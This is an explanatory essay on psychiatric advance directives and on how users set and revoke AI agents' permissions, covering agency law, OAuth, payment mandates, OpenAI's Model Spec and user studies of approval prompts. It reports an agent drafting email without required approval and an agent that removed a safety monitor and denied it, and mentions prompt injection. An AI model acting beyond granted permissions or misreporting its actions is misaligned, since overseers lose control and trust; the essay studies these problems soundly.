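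The main disagreement is over whether something can be good or bad for a person who can no longer care about it. Ordinary morality gives Dworkin's view some support, since most people think it wrongs the dead to ignore their wills or slander them. But Margo, unlike the dead, can still enjoy her life. Dresser seems right that a directive should not deprive a contented patient of simple, life-saving treatment. Her point about ignorance is weaker against someone who nursed a parent through the disease and knew what she was refusing.

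Dutch law permits euthanasia for people with advanced dementia on the basis of an earlier written request, but doctors struggle to apply its criteria (Coers, 2024). In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman who had made such a request but had also written that she wanted to choose the moment herself. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and ruled that doctors may interpret an unclear request in light of the circumstances.

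### Is the later self the same person?

A more radical objection is that the woman who signed the directive and the woman in the nursing home are different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, are what matter in survival, and that they come in degrees. If dementia has destroyed nearly all of them, the signer was deciding for a stranger and had no right to refuse antibiotics on her behalf.

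Allen Buchanan answered in 1988 that the objection relies on an implausibly high standard for remaining the same person. Ordinary ageing and forgetting do not turn people into someone else, so remaining the same person must require fairly little continuity. A patient who falls below even that level may no longer be a person at all, in which case there is no new person for the directive to wrong. The objection also implies that if Margo were someone new, she would no longer be married or have a claim to her own house, which few people would accept.

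Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. He is not ill, and he fully understands what he is asking for. Some readers feel that his wife should keep her promise. Under medical law, the older man's wishes would prevail, because advance directives guard against a loss of capacity and he has only changed his mind. An assistant that judges by behaviour alone could easily mistake a change of mind for a loss of capacity, or the reverse.

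### Why bipolar disorder is different

Dresser's appeal to present interests is much weaker against Dana's directive than against Margo's. Margo will never recover and judge what others did in her name, so the conflict is between her past values and her present pleasure. Dana will recover and judge, probably within weeks or months, and she will have to live with the debts. Her present wishes, which will probably last only that long, conflict with both her values and her interests for years afterwards.

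Dana also knows more than Margo could have known. She has been manic before and can describe how an episode starts and how it harmed her. If the arrangement goes badly, she can change it before the next episode. The worry about identity hardly applies to her either, since after she recovers she will have the same memories and plans as when she signed. Scholten and colleagues compared studies of patients, professionals and others involved in psychiatric care in three countries, and found that few participants raised this worry. Participants were more concerned about vague instructions, pressure from relatives, and staff who could not find the document.

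*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a British survey, analysed written answers from 565 people with the condition, 82% of whom endorsed self-binding directives. Most supporters said that their thinking changes in a definite way when they are unwell. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, so the true level of support may be lower.

Timing remains difficult. A self-binding directive is most useful early in an episode, before the damage is done, but at that stage the person may still have capacity. If she does, overriding her is no different from overruling the middle-aged Russian. The survey identifies this as the main concern about such directives. The problem is worse for an assistant, because it could notice Dana's first bad night long before anyone could show that she had lost capacity.

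### Do written instructions work?

A directive can have sound moral authority and still fail in practice. In *Enough* (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills do fail. For a living will to work, people have to write one, know what they will want, and say it clearly. The document must then reach the people making the decision, and they must understand it and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider found problems at every step. Fewer than one in five Americans had a living will, despite years of official encouragement. Almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed within periods as short as two years. Doctors could learn little from phrases like "no heroic measures".

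Fagerlin and Schneider's strongest evidence against living wills came from a randomized trial that Peter Ditto, Fagerlin and others published in 2001. The researchers asked 401 older patients which treatments they would want in various situations, and asked the relative or friend each had chosen as a proxy to predict the answers. Proxies who had seen the patient's living will predicted no better than those who had not. Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that most people should simply appoint a proxy. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the arguments about AI and patients' preferences, repeats two of their complaints, that most people never write a directive and that existing directives often do not fit the situation.

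Later studies reported better results for living wills. In 2010 Maria Silveira and colleagues looked at older Americans who had died after losing the ability to decide for themselves. Of those whose living wills asked for limited care, 83% had received it, as had 97% of those who asked for comfort care only. The researchers relied on relatives' accounts, and the patients might have received the same care without a document. Karen Detering and colleagues had stronger evidence from a trial of 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over in Melbourne, in which trained staff helped half of them think through and record their wishes. Among the 56 who died within six months, doctors knew and followed the wishes of 86% of those who had this help and 30% of those who did not, though the conversations may well have helped more than the documents.

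Fagerlin and Schneider themselves made an exception for patients whose medical situation is clear, whose crisis is close, and whose preferences are strong and specific. Dana nearly fits this description. She is describing something that has already happened to her, whereas a healthy 40-year-old has to guess how she would feel about a feeding tube.

### Trials of crisis plans

Psychiatric directives have better trial evidence than living wills. Researchers usually count compulsory admissions as the outcome, because hospitals record them reliably and most patients want to avoid them.

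An English trial in 2004 had good results with joint crisis plans, which a patient negotiates with her clinicians. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues then ran a much larger trial, CRIMSON, with 64 community mental health teams (*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, 2013). They randomly assigned 569 people with severe mental illness to have a plan or receive the usual care. Of those assigned a plan, 49 (18%) had a compulsory admission, compared with 56 (20%) of those receiving the usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients with plans did report slightly better relationships with their clinicians.

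In the large trial, some sites did not carry out the plans fully, and clinicians often added the planning to routine meetings where patients' wishes got little attention. In the small 2004 trial, a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew led the planning. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a set of proposals for law reform, attributes the different results mainly to the clinicians' commitment, which was strong in the small trial and weak in the large one. This is plausible, but small early trials often show better results than the large ones that follow, for reasons unrelated to commitment.

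Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, had more success in France. They recruited 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been in hospital against their will in the past year. They offered half of them a directive form and help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the comparison group. The people offered directives also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of recovery, although about a third of all participants missed the final interview.

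The directives are unlikely to have worked by telling doctors what to do, because only 107 of the 196 people in the group completed one and only 29 used it in a crisis. The number of people admitted to hospital was also not significantly lower. In the group with directives, 70 people were admitted at least once, 17 of them only voluntarily. In the comparison group, 79 people were admitted, all of them compulsorily at least once. Tinland and colleagues suggest that writing a directive made people more willing to accept a hospital bed when they needed it. The peer workers, whom the comparison group never met, may also have contributed.

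*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports on two meta-analyses, one that found 25% fewer compulsory admissions with crisis plans and another that found 23% fewer. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the second covered 13 trials of four approaches, with 2,970 patients in all, and only advance statements and plans clearly helped. The 25% figure is less certain than it looks because one of its five trials, from Zürich, lost a third of its intervention group. Without that trial, the estimate falls to 22% and the margin of error just includes no effect.

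The newest trial is too small to settle the matter. Johnson, Birken and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention*, adapted the Zürich programme for England and tried it with 80 people nearing the end of a compulsory stay, to find out whether a larger trial would be practical. A mental health worker offered each person in the intervention group four planning sessions and then monthly calls for a year. Among those the researchers could trace, 26 of 35 people in the intervention group avoided another detention, compared with 23 of 34 who had the usual care. The programme was hard to carry out, as six of the 38 people in the intervention group never started and only 14 finished a statement of their treatment preferences.

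*Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* (Nomura and Kanou, 2026) argues that such trials have mostly tested poor delivery. It cites research in which staff looked at psychiatric directives in only about 20% of crises. An assistant could largely solve this problem, since it would have Dana's directive available at three in the morning and could remind her what she wrote. Judging by the French evidence, a reminder that helps her accept care may be more useful than the power to override her.

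None of these trials tested self-binding. The plans in the pooled trials had no legal force, and a fall in compulsory admissions is an odd measure of success for a plan in which someone requests compulsory admission. Evidence that crisis plans help people doesn't show that it helps to hold them to a plan they now reject.

### Could an AI be the proxy?

If a proxy usually works better than a form, Dana might want to appoint the assistant, which has read her messages for years and is always available. *The Roboagents Are Coming!* (2026), an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, discusses chatbots with authority to make medical decisions for patients who have lost capacity. It considers a personal AI companion and a chatbot not trained on the patient's values. It raises problems of autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' wellbeing, and calls for the law to clarify the status of such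 agents. The American Psychiatric Association currently describes an agent as a person whom the hospital can reach and who can negotiate for the patient.

A chatbot that knows nothing about the patient's values is hard to defend as her proxy, because it could offer only a general opinion about what is best. The companion has a better claim, but if it authorized or refused an expensive treatment, the family could reasonably ask who had trained it and whether its developer had an interest in the decision.

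A more modest proposal is to keep a human in charge and use AI to predict what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people close to a patient predicted treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, sex, religion and other traits. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work. Critics objected that a patient deserves a decision based on her own reasons, not on what people like her tend to prefer.

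Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version based on the individual. They would fine-tune a language model on material about one person, such as her writing, to predict her choices. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would predict better than a spouse. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the proposal and offers another AI-based method in its place. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), the proponents answer all the published criticisms they know of. They accept that some have weight but deny that these are reasons not to develop the tool.

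Dana's case shows a problem for any predictor trained on someone's messages. She wrote a great deal during manic episodes, so a model trained on all her messages would partly learn what she wants when she is ill. Someone would have to decide which messages show the real Dana, which is the question the model was supposed to answer.

Even with a perfect prediction, the assistant would have only presumed consent. Prediction is most useful for patients who left no instructions and can no longer give any. Dana can give instructions as soon as she is well, so the assistant would do better to help her write them down. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* likewise argues for digital tools that help people make their own choices.

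### A directive for Dana

Dana's one-sentence request lacked almost everything that the Dutch and Washington laws require. Once she has recovered, she could sit down with her psychiatrist and write something like this:

1. *Trigger.* On four nights out of seven I send messages between 1 and 5 a.m., and in the same week I spend over $1,500 beyond my usual bills. Ignore nights when I am travelling and purchases I told you about beforehand.
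2. *First steps.* Tell me what you have noticed and play the message I recorded for this moment. At the same time, send my psychiatrist these words only: "The warning signs in Dana's directive have appeared. Please call her."
3. *Overnight hold.* Hold any payment over $500, except rent and bills, until 9 a.m. I can release it by telling you to.
4. *Confirmation.* Only my psychiatrist and a second clinician, at least one of whom has examined me, can confirm that I lack capacity to manage my spending. You cannot.
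5. *After confirmation.* Keep holding such payments for up to seven days, even if I object. Tell my sister that you are doing so. She can release any payment. End the holds early if either clinician finds that I have regained capacity.
6. *Limits.* Do not cancel orders, contact anyone else or show anyone my messages.
7. *Revocation.* "Stop" ends the conversation and any overnight hold. "I revoke my directive" ends the whole arrangement at once, unless a confirmation under clause 4 is in force.
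8. *Expiry.* This directive ends after one year, or after any episode in which you use it, unless I sign it again.

The numbers are examples, and Dana should take hers from the records of past episodes. The idea of a recorded message comes from Johnson and colleagues, whose participants could leave advice for their future selves. The expiry date is there because directives go out of date, a problem Scholten and colleagues heard about in all three countries.

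Clause 2 deliberately has the assistant message the psychiatrist at the same moment it tells Dana. Someone has to alert the psychiatrist before she can assess Dana, so at that point the law still presumes that Dana has capacity. If the assistant asked Dana first and she said no, it could send the message only by overriding her. Sending it at the same moment avoids this, because Dana has already agreed to the message and has not yet refused it. She may be angry later, so she needs to understand when she signs that she will get no chance to veto it.

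Clause 7 leaves a gap because Dana can end the whole arrangement early in an episode by typing the revocation words. A waiting period would make that harder, but it would also bind Dana when she is well and has simply changed her mind. By the time she revokes during an episode, the psychiatrist will at least have received the message and can call, as any doctor might.

The document's legal force is uncertain. A Washington directive may include provisions about the author's "personal affairs", according to the Revised Code of Washington's *Execution of directive* (2018), but that does not mean a bank or a software company must carry them out. Dana would be safer if she also gave her sister a power of attorney over her money and the company agreed in writing to follow the directive. The clinicians must also agree, since the plan depends on their answering. If the psychiatrist is on holiday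 and nobody covers for her, the assistant can only hold a payment overnight, and Dana can release it just by asking.

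## How do people give AI agents permission to act?

Dana's directive gives jobs to her sister and to her assistant. The law has detailed rules for the sister, because people have long sent others to buy, sell and sign for them. For the assistant, Dana depends mostly on settings and technical limits, which software companies designed mainly to stop agents from leaking data or damaging files.

### The law of agency

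Lawyers use "agent" for a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. If Dana asks her sister to sell her car for at least $8,000, the sister has actual authority to accept $8,500. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. Suppose Dana tells a dealer that her sister is handling the sale, then privately tells her sister to accept nothing under $10,000. If the sister sells the car to the dealer for $8,500, he can normally keep it, because he had good reason to think she could sell it. Dana can claim the loss from her sister, who had a duty to follow Dana's instructions.

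A principal can nearly always revoke an agent's authority, even if she promised not to. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but outsiders may keep relying on the agent's apparent authority until they have reason to know it was revoked. So Dana would have to tell the dealer as well as her sister.

A traditional power of attorney ends when the principal loses capacity, which is when Dana would need it. A durable power of attorney continues through incapacity. It usually takes effect on signing, so Dana would have to trust her sister not to use it too soon. A springing power of attorney begins only when a stated event occurs, usually the principal's incapacity. That protects Dana's independence while she is well, but someone has to prove that the event has occurred. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law that many states have adopted, a physician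 or licensed psychologist certifies the incapacity unless the principal has named someone else. A person in a manic episode may refuse to see a physician or psychologist.

If Dana trusts her sister, a durable power of attorney is probably the better choice. However, neither kind of power stops Dana from spending. Her sister could move the savings to a safer account, but the bank would still honour Dana's card.

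An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program cannot agree to take on duties, and it has no money of its own to compensate anyone. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

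The program's actions can still legally bind the user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. Dana may therefore owe money for a sofa that her assistant ordered, although the assistant owes her no duty of loyalty. Technical limits have to provide much of the protection that a human agent's duties would.

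### Turning a wish into a rule

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. In their account, the user specifies what she wants, the system derives an internal policy from that, and a mechanism enforces the policy when the agent tries to act.

The proposals differ in how much work the user does to set a policy. In five, she does none, and an AI model predicts the policy from her request or its context. In six, she can describe the policy in plain language, in five she chooses from a fixed list of options, and in one she can write it as program code.

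Misunderstandings can arise when a system derives a rule from a user's instruction. Suppose Dana writes, "Don't let me blow my money at night," and the system turns this into a rule that blocks any purchase over $200 between midnight and six. The assistant will follow that rule, which could stop her from booking an emergency vet. Dana agreed to her own sentence, but she has not really consented to the rule unless she has seen it.

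A developer can enforce permissions with ordinary code, which applies a rule the same way every time, or with a model that judges each action. A model handles vague rules better, but text in a malicious email can mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. Of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner examined, none combined little effort for the user, formally defined policies and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which is a serious gap for anyone whose wishes or health may change.

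### Prompts, standing rules and automated review

Commercial agents rely heavily on approval prompts, in which the agent asks the user to allow or refuse a single action just before taking it, as in ChatGPT Wallet. This method is the closest to consent as doctors understand it, but it requires the user's attention every time, and people become less attentive when they face many prompts (approval fatigue).

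A standing rule saves effort because it covers a whole class of actions. In the Claude chatbot, made by Anthropic, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". If someone always allows email, the assistant can send a receipt to her accountant or a worried note to her brother without asking her first.

Another way to reduce prompts is automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead. The model's approval is at best a judgement that the action fits what the user already agreed to, and does not count as the user's consent. A user who turns on automated review is therefore delegating that judgement to the model.

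In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents by granting them permissions, setting tasks and then revoking the permissions. Claude, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Claude's explanation was that the request implied permission. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft is harmless, but a user who picks that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handled this better, with a reviewer that was off by default and that users could openly switch on or off.

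In its chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where it controlled a remote browser, it offered no permission settings and used Gmail freely. These products change quickly, and the tests took place before OpenAI launched its dots.

### What an access scope covers

Before an agent can send an email at all, it needs access to the account. Many services grant this through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account held with another company. It works roughly like this:

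1. The assistant sends the user to her email provider, where she signs in. The assistant never sees her password.
2. The provider lists the access that the assistant wants, such as "read your email" or "send email on your behalf". Each item is a scope.
3. If she agrees, the provider gives the assistant a token, a string of characters that acts as a temporary key. It often adds a longer-lasting token for obtaining new keys.
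4. The assistant presents the key with each request, and the provider refuses anything outside the scopes.

The provider enforces OAuth scopes with its own code, so they hold even if a model misbehaves. But scopes usually specify the type of access, but not its purpose. An assistant with permission to send email can confirm a dentist's appointment, and it can also tell the user's employer that she is ill. A user who wants to allow only the first needs another control.

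### Buying while the user is away

Payments need tighter limits, especially when the user is not there to approve them. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses "mandates", digital records signed cryptographically so that any later change is detectable.

If the user is present, she signs a mandate for a particular basket of goods at a particular price. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. For example, she might authorize the agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, for no more than $300, and set an expiry date. The agent can complete the purchase once it finds tickets that meet her conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

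In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed a broader system that would extend OAuth and a related identity standard with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records what the user has authorized the agent to do and for how long. A website could check all three before dealing with the agent. With a system like this, the dealer in the story of Dana's car could look up the sister's limits instead of relying on appearances.

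Like a fingerprint scan, both designs show that someone agreed, but not that she understood the proposal or had the mental capacity to consent. The payment protocol is also meant to prove that a purchase is authorized, whereas Dana mainly wants to slow purchases down.

### The scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec

OAuth limits access and a mandate limits a purchase, but a job such as planning a trip involves many kinds of action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public guidance on how its models should behave, has rules for whole jobs. It requires the assistant and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which limits what the assistant may do, spend or access without asking. The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue along the way, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval.

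A product's design can set the scope of an agent's permission, as when a programmer turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically. The assistant can also negotiate the scope with the user. For example, when a user asks for a business trip to London, the assistant repeats the plan back before booking anything: flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, no more than $4,000, payment through the saved travel account, and everything done within 24 hours. The user can correct the rules the assistant drew from the request before they apply.

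OpenAI recommends storing the scope in a record that the platform can check and audit. Its sample record has five fields:

- `allowed_tools`: the tools that the assistant may use.
- `latest_time`: when its permission runs out.
- `max_cost`: the most it may spend.
- `tool_constraints`: limits on how it uses each tool.
- `additional_details`: anything else, in free text.

Many of the conditions in a wellbeing arrangement would end up in the free text, where a model has to apply them, because code can easily compare a price with `max_cost` but cannot interpret "only if I seem unwell".

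Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the assistant must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. People forget what they agreed to, and the time limit keeps a forgotten permission from lasting indefinitely.

The strictest rule is that the assistant may not act outside the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. It has to tell the user and ask for a wider scope. In a related example from OpenAI, the assistant may offer a user advice on approaching a peer they are having difficulty with, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, it could not text a user's brother about her sleep unless she had authorized it.

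Human agents have slightly more freedom. In 1874 an English court made a horse's owner pay for its stabling after a railway company found nobody at the station to collect it. But in 1921 another English court held a railway liable for selling tomatoes that had started to go bad during a strike, because the company could have contacted the owner first. The second case is the closer comparison because an assistant can usually ask. Another reason to be stricter with software is that a widely used model could mistake a busy month for mania in thousands of people, where a sister would make that mistake about one.

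Even within the scope, OpenAI wants the assistant to keep side effects small and favour actions it can easily undo. If a user asks it to clear out her inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. In Dana's case, this favours holding a payment overnight over cancelling an order.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well the models follow these rules. OpenAI has published evaluations of compliance with the Spec, but they cover text-only interactions, and the company measures agents' behaviour internally. Written rules also need enforcement. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

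### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced that version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. OpenAI reorganized the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

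In OpenAI's Model Spec, fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the app developer's instructions, and then the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

He also found that OpenAI had moved the section on side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. The practical effect may be small, because users could already accept costly side effects when they agreed on a scope. But someone in Dana's position could now tell the assistant to stop worrying about non-refundable purchases, and that instruction would override the Spec's general caution.

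The model may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, and it must support attempts to correct it or shut it down. It may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will later think as a decision they have already made. The same applies to Dana, because even a correct prediction of her view would give the assistant only presumed consent.

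The sample fields and the shutdown timer come from the 2025 text, so developers should check the current version before relying on either as OpenAI policy. Both are still sensible ways to write down a permission.

### When agents pass work to other agents

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to cancel a holiday. To support a refund claim, the assistant tells a travel company's agent that Dana has been ill, and that agent passes the claim to an insurer's agent. Dana agreed to a cancellation, but two companies now hold information about her health, including one she may never have heard of.

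Agency law restricts such chains of delegation to ensure that the principal has chosen, or at least allowed, everyone who acts for her. A human agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent can delegate authority only if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

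OpenAI took nearly the same position in the 2025 Spec, which classed creating sub-agents as a high-risk activity that needs explicit authorization. The assistant must also ensure that every sub-agent and third party keeps to the original scope and obeys later changes, including requests to stop. An assistant may be able to guarantee this for sub-agents it creates, but it can only ask the insurer's agent to comply and may have no way to check whether it does.

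Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts. They point out that a human supervisor may see only the final result and miss the important event, which happened earlier in a delegated task. Another company may control the logs that would explain it. Fuller logs would make it easier to find out who did what, but they would also preserve private details that the user wanted to protect, such as the fact that Dana was ill.

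Cryptography can stop permissions from growing as they pass down a chain. In 2014, researchers at Google and elsewhere described "macaroons", tokens whose restrictions any holder can add to but nobody can remove. Dana's assistant could pass on a token that works only for one booking and only until Friday. This strongly protects limits that code can check, but a restriction such as "do not mention my illness" still depends on what each agent chooses to write.

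Revoking a permission has to follow the same chain as granting it, and it can fail at several points. When a user withdraws an OAuth permission, the service can cancel the longer-lasting token at once, but the temporary one may keep working until it expires, often for up to an hour, unless the service checks each token against a central list. Michael and Roesner found that once users gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, permission to read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and still had it if the user reopened them. Apart from any controls in the operating system, the only permanent remedy they found was to uninstall the app.

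If Dana says "stop" during the cancellation, her own assistant may stop immediately while the travel company's agent continues with its own access key. Short expiry times reduce this risk because the permission ends even if her message does not reach every agent. However, they do not erase information the insurer has already received. The safest course is to send less information and to ask Dana before sharing any of it with another company.

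### A scope for Dana's assistant

Dana could turn her directive into a scope with the five fields from the 2025 Spec:

| Field | Dana's entry |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Read the times of my messages and the amounts of my payments. Hold and release payments. Message my psychiatrist and my sister. |
| `tool_constraints` | Hold only payments over $500, never rent or bills, until 9 a.m. After two clinicians confirm that I lack capacity, hold them for up to seven days. Send my psychiatrist only the agreed words. Write to my sister only after the confirmation, and only about the holds. |
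| `max_cost` | No purchases. Up to $30 in late fees if a hold causes them. |
| `latest_time` | One year from today, or the end of the first episode in which you use this scope. |
| `additional_details` | Follow the trigger and the revocation terms in my directive. Do not pass this task, or anything about my health, to another agent or company. |

This is far clearer than "step in", and a company could test much of it in advance. But the way OpenAI ranks instructions undermines the seven-day hold. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one replaces the earlier one. Dana's directive and her message "release my money" have the same rank because both come from the user, so the message replaces the directive, even after two clinicians have confirmed that she lacks capacity.

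A company that built an app for advance directives could avoid this by storing Dana's directive as a developer instruction, which takes priority over anything she types. She would then need a reliable way to change it when she is well, or the company would control a promise she made to herself.

The time limit is also hard to set. A 24-hour limit suits a trip to London, but Dana's permission has to last until an episode that may be months away. If it expired every week, she might have to renew it during the episode, when she is least likely to agree. She could instead grant two scopes. One would last a year and let the assistant only read the times and amounts. The other would let it act, starting at the trigger and expiring after seven days. This resembles a springing power of attorney and has the same weakness, since somebody must decide whether the event has occurred.

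The record also cannot give the assistant abilities it lacks. A hold works only if the bank or payment service offers one, and only on accounts Dana has connected, so she could still pay with another card.

Finally, the scope covers only the danger that Dana foresaw. If she writes one night that she wants to die, the assistant may not message her sister, because no clinician has confirmed anything, and its permission to message her psychiatrist depends on late nights and spending. Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant could urge her to get help and ask whether it may contact someone, but it could not widen the scope on its own, however sure it was that she would want it to.

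## Do approval prompts and standing rules protect users?

Dana's scope would settle many decisions in advance, but most agents still depend on approval prompts and standing rules. These protect a user only if she reads the prompts carefully, chooses rules that settle actual decisions, and has an agent that follows them. Researchers have begun to measure how often these conditions hold, mostly with programmers, shoppers and people sorting their email.

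### How carefully people read prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This may be because plans contain more to correct, or because users are more likely to read them.

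Anthropic also paid a research vendor to study 1,053 professional testers. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of all testers, 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands.

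Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review its default, so it was arguing for its own product. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would cost them nothing, and people may look harder when their own files are at risk. The decline over a session is more difficult to dismiss, since the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end. (Some of it could come from quick clickers, who get through more prompts.)

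Programmers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the real share is higher.

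Careful reading doesn't help much if the prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command but not its effect on the files. Because the paper covers only failures, it can't show how often prompts prevented them, but it does show why someone might approve a harmful command in good faith.

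People can also work hard at supervision and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studies agents on web pages with manipulative designs. People who supervised an agent avoided more of these designs, often by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But supervising took more mental effort and left them feeling less in control, and they themselves noticed fewer of the designs.

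### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Standing rules ought to help, because people who face fewer prompts can think more about each one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for those tasks, and the other seven overreached by going beyond what the user had requested.

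Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Case by case.** 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review.** For 44 people, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. A few harmless actions outside these classes ran automatically.

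Participants with standing rules had the weakest protection. They blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the case-by-case group and 54% in the group with automated review. After statistical adjustment, the gap with the case-by-case group was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap with the automated review group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

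Standing rules rarely let overreaching actions through without a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most overreaching actions reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 they saw. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically.

| Overreaching action | Approved, case by case | Approved, automated review | Approved, standing rule of "ask" |
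|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
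| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Approval fatigue is a poor explanation for the last column, because people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts on average, while the case-by-case group saw 18. Part of the difference arises because the column leaves out people who had chosen "never", who were probably the most cautious. But this doesn't fully explain it, since the group with standing rules still blocked less overall when Yan counted everyone. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt that they had already been careful, though Yan's data are not enough to test this idea.

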